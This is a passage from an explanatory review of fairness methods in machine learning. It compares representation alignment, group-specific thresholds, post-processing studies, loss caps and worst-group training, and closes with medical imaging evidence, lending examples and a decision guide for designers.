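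Collecting data isn't always possible, and researchers have often used fair representation methods to try to improve predictions for a badly served group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) argues that these methods can't do so when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

They divide the features into those that the condition itself causes, such as a skin lesion, and those that the sensitive attribute causes, such as skin tone. A dataset is unbiased, in their terms, if the second kind adds nothing to the prediction for someone who knows the first kind. They assume that an ordinary model's representation keeps the features that carry information about the label and ignores the rest. Then they define two properties of marginal alignment:

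- It is effective if the ordinary representation would contain information about the group and the aligned one contains none.
- It is harmless if, on the test data, the aligned representation carries as much information about the label as all the features together.

Alignment can't be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. It is effective only if the ordinary model used the group-related features, which means the training data are biased. It is harmless only if leaving those features out doesn't hurt performance on the test data, which means the test data are unbiased.

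Jones and colleagues wrongly infer in their proof that a representation with the same distribution in every group can't depend on the group-related features. The bank's percentile encoder from an earlier section is a counterexample, because it uses each applicant's group and is still marginally aligned.

Let s be the probability of a positive label given all the features. If a representation Z loses no information about the label, it must determine s. If Z also has the same distribution in both groups, then so does s. An ordinary model that keeps only s therefore has no group information for alignment to remove. The same argument, applied to people with the same label, extends the result to conditional alignment.

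The argument depends heavily on the assumption that ordinary training keeps only information that predicts the label, but real networks keep more. In the X-ray experiments by Parikh and colleagues, conditional alignment removed much of the information about sex with almost no loss in diagnostic performance.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large the harm is, and it concerns information about the label, not the accuracy gap. It undermines alignment as a way to improve predictions, but a designer who values equal accuracy in itself may accept some harm.

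### Experiments with biased training data

Jones and colleagues tested their argument on five medical image datasets covering chest X-rays, skin and the retina. They used sex, race, age or skin type as the sensitive attribute, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They compared ordinary training with one marginal and one conditional adversarial method, using five random seeds each time, for 660 training runs in total.

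When the training and test images came from the same unaltered data, alignment lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all eleven combinations. This was also true of the conditional method.

They then damaged the training data for one group in three ways and tested on undamaged images. The table pairs each kind of damage with a real-world cause adapted from *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025).

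| Damage to half of one group's positive cases | How it could arise | Effect of alignment on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | Clinics scan one group at a different stage of disease | Higher accuracy, if images clearly reveal the group |
| Missing images | One group has less access to healthcare | Little benefit |
| Labelled as healthy | Software reads reports in one language less well | Little benefit |

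The effect also depended on how easily a classifier could identify the group from the image. Jones and Glocker measured this with AUROC, which ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal images to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. Alignment helped the damaged group when the AUROC was high and substantially lowered accuracy for both groups when it was low.

A separate experiment by Jones and Glocker suggests why. They mislabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases and trained ordinary models. Accuracy didn't fall significantly for any combination of dataset and group attribute where the AUROC for predicting group membership was below 0.9. A model that can't tell the groups apart has to learn one rule for everyone, so the other group's correct labels outweigh the wrong ones and alignment has little to correct.

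This evidence supports using alignment only when the training data contain a group-related pattern that will be absent when the model is in use, and the features reveal the group. Designers rarely know for certain whether both conditions hold. The experiments also used one adversary weight per method for all datasets, so better tuning might have helped on some of them.

### When people with the same label differ

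Conditional alignment treats everyone with the same label as interchangeable. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease. It is severe in 20 people in group 0 and 60 in group 1, and the features perfectly distinguish severe cases from mild ones. The encoder marks each sick person as "urgent" or "not urgent". Alignment requires the same share of "urgent" codes in both groups, say 40%. The encoder then marks 20 mild cases in group 0 as urgent and 20 severe cases in group 1 as not urgent. Every diagnosis is still correct, so the accuracy gap and the equalized-odds gap are both zero despite these errors in severity.

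No other share does better, because Zhao and Gordon's lower bound, applied to severity among the sick, means the groups' rates of misplaced patients must add up to at least 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

Equal error rates can also be a poor target when severity differs between groups. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones in both groups. If 80% of cases in group 0 are mild but only 40% in group 1, the model misses 25% of sick patients in group 0 and 15% in group 1, even though equally ill patients are equally likely to be detected. A model that ignores group can equalize these rates only by detecting severe and mild cases equally often. If it can't detect more than 70% of mild cases, it must then miss at least 30% of severe ones, which leaves both groups worse off.

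If the records include severity, the designer can align Z separately at each severity level. Otherwise, leaving Z unaligned and adjusting only the final decisions is safer.

### Whether equal error is worth the loss

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down, which in cancer screening means missing more cancers in one group solely to match another. They argue that it harms people needlessly where accuracy is valuable in itself. They also argue that it shows too little concern for the people affected, can stigmatise them, and wastes an opportunity to help disadvantaged groups. They think it can rarely be justified in practice, and that researchers end up doing it because a gap between groups is easier to measure than welfare.

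The best reply is that a group's error rate sometimes matters relative to other groups' rates. If a court's risk tool is wrong more often for one group, members of that group bear more of the harm from the state's uncertainty. A defendant in that group may reasonably object to this even if equalizing the error rates would not make the tool more accurate for them.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that requiring equal error rates shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. In the bank example, the bank can't profit from its ten years of data on group 0 until it learns more about group 1. If it does learn more, the loss of accuracy would be temporary.

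This reply works only if errors hurt the decision maker and the decision maker can improve the data. A bank loses money when it makes too many bad loans, but in cancer screening, missed diagnoses harm patients while the hospital looks for better data. The case for strict equality is therefore stronger in lending and in court than in medicine.

A minimum standard avoids much of the dispute. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring an acceptable rate for every group, such as detecting at least 85% of cancers, and letting some groups do better. The wording matters because, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out, some formal versions of helping the worst off still require equality between groups, so a model can satisfy them by making every group worse off.

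Some losses to the better-served group come from scarcity, not from levelling down. If a bank can make only 100 loans, each extra loan to one group means one fewer for the other. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates this unavoidable loss from losses that the fairness method adds.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest alternative keeps the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off on the score. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this for equalized odds. Each cut-off gives a false positive rate and a true positive rate, and the pairs for all cut-offs trace out a group's ROC curve. Equalized odds requires all groups to have the same pair of rates.

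Suppose that, at an FPR of 0.10, the score finds 80% of true positives in group 0 and 60% in group 1. At that FPR, the highest true positive rate the groups can share is group 1's 60%. Bringing group 0 down to it requires random decisions for people whose scores fall between two cut-offs. Chen and colleagues consider such decisions unjustifiable in clinical work. Allowing a small equalized-odds gap can make them unnecessary.

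For equal accuracy as well, the designer picks the shared point where FPR equals FNR.

A designer who wants only equal accuracy can choose a cut-off for each group so that their error rates match. The lowest error rate the groups can share is the worse-served group's rate at its best cut-off. If the usual cut-off is the best one for each sex in Zhao and Gordon's network, women's error rate has to rise from 8.0% to men's 19.5%. The overall error rate then rises from 15.7% to 19.5%, and the model is no more accurate for men.

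Using group-specific thresholds requires knowing each person's group at decision time, which law or policy may forbid. To choose the thresholds, the designer also needs labelled records that include each person's group.

### Comparisons with representation methods

Cruz and Hardt (2023) made the largest direct comparison in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, with up to four racial groups, and measured accuracy and the equalized-odds gap. The methods they compared included Zemel and colleagues' prototype representations and several that build fairness into training.

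Earlier comparisons had often given the methods different underlying models and different permitted equalized-odds gaps. Cruz and Hardt removed both differences. They set group thresholds on each model's scores to maximize accuracy and selected the most accurate model. Then they reset its thresholds to meet each permitted gap. In all eleven evaluations, this model was at least as accurate as every other model at every permitted gap, within the margin of error. The prototype method could achieve small gaps, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

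The result has a theoretical basis. Hardt and colleagues proved that applying a separate threshold for each group to the best possible score gives the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds, and that a score close to the best gives a predictor close to the best. On tabular data, ordinary models probably produce scores close enough to the best.

Cruz and Hardt did not test adversarial or conditional alignment, or use image or text data. Their thresholds also use each person's race at decision time, while an encoder can work without it. On three of their five main datasets, the most accurate model was produced by a fairness method, so such methods sometimes produce better scores even if they aren't the best way to equalize errors.

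Two other comparisons concern demographic parity. In *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) calculated the best accuracy that any representation can allow for a given total variation distance between groups. The calculation uses only ordinary classifiers, so a designer can find this limit before training an encoder. Normalizing flows fell short of it. On the Adult dataset, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) found that optimised decision rules applied to an ordinary logistic regression clearly outperformed a method that builds fairness into training.

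### Post-processing in eight domains

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests one widely used tool for group thresholds in eight evaluations, in fields including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Two evaluations use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources.

Across 21 pairs of model and evaluation, the tool's equalized-odds setting reduced the equalized-odds gap in 15. The gap shrank in 12 of the 14 pairs where it started above 0.2, but in only 3 of the 7 where it started below 0.1. In agricultural lending, one gap grew from 0.073 to 0.177.

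The demographic parity setting showed a similar pattern. It helped in 9 of the 14 pairs with a gap above 0.2 and made matters worse in 3 of the 4 with a gap below 0.05. After better measurement, it also helped in the other five pairs with a gap above 0.2. Four of those failures had come from groups with fewer than 30 test records, and the fifth had occurred because Narla chose the thresholds on the same records used to train the model.

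The demographic parity setting reduced accuracy by 1 to 16 percentage points on the law school data, by 7 to 13 points on the healthcare data, and by at most 3.5 points on the criminal justice and census data. Some of this loss occurred because the tool optimized balanced accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy.

A model can predict default at similar rates across groups and still be wrong about many borrowers. In one lending case, the model initially predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the intervention, the ratio was close to 1 because the model predicted default for about 40% of each of the four groups. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted, so the model wrongly flagged at least a fifth of all borrowers.

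Narla didn't measure the accuracy gap, so the study supports group thresholds only as a way to reduce large differences in error rates.

### Loss caps and worst-group training

Training with a cap on each group's loss minimises the overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. The designer needs the sensitive attribute during training but not at decision time. If the ordinary model already meets the cap, overall accuracy does not change. With a tighter cap, overall accuracy falls as training shifts effort to the group with the higher error. No model can meet a cap lower than that group's noise.

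The cap doesn't require equal accuracy. If the limit is 0.15 and the better-served group has an error of 0.08, the accuracy gap can be as large as 0.07. In Chi and colleagues' experiments, such a cap reduced the gap less than their alignment methods did.

Worst-group training replaces the limit with the objective of minimizing the largest group error. It also needs the attribute only during training. At the solution, either the errors are equal or the worst-served group has the lowest error this kind of model can give it. In the second case, a gap remains, and closing it would require making the model less accurate for the other groups. *Resource-constrained Fairness* describes the principle as raising the harm to other groups only when necessary.

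The evidence for equal accuracy is weak here too. FairBatch, a related method, left the largest gap in Khalili and colleagues' test on law students' grades, as one would expect if the remaining gap came from noise.

### A short guide

The designer should first plot each group's error against the number of training records. If the gap between groups is still shrinking as records are added, or if a useful feature is missing for one group, the designer should get better data before trying any of these methods. The table applies when a gap remains and the designer has decided that equal accuracy is worth the trade-offs.

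| Will others reuse the representation? | Is the group known at decision time? | Base rates | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Any | Most accurate model available, with group thresholds |
| No | No | Equal | Worst-group training, or conditional alignment of the final score |
| No | No | Unequal | Worst-group training or a loss cap; conditional alignment with balanced errors if equalized odds also matters |
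| Yes | Either | Equal | Conditional alignment of Z |
| Yes | Either | Unequal | Conditional alignment of Z, with each team balancing its own FPR and FNR |

The rows on reuse apply only to the label used in the alignment, and a new label needs its own checks. If people with that label differ between groups in ways that matter to later users, such as disease severity, the designer should share an unaligned representation and let each team set its own thresholds.
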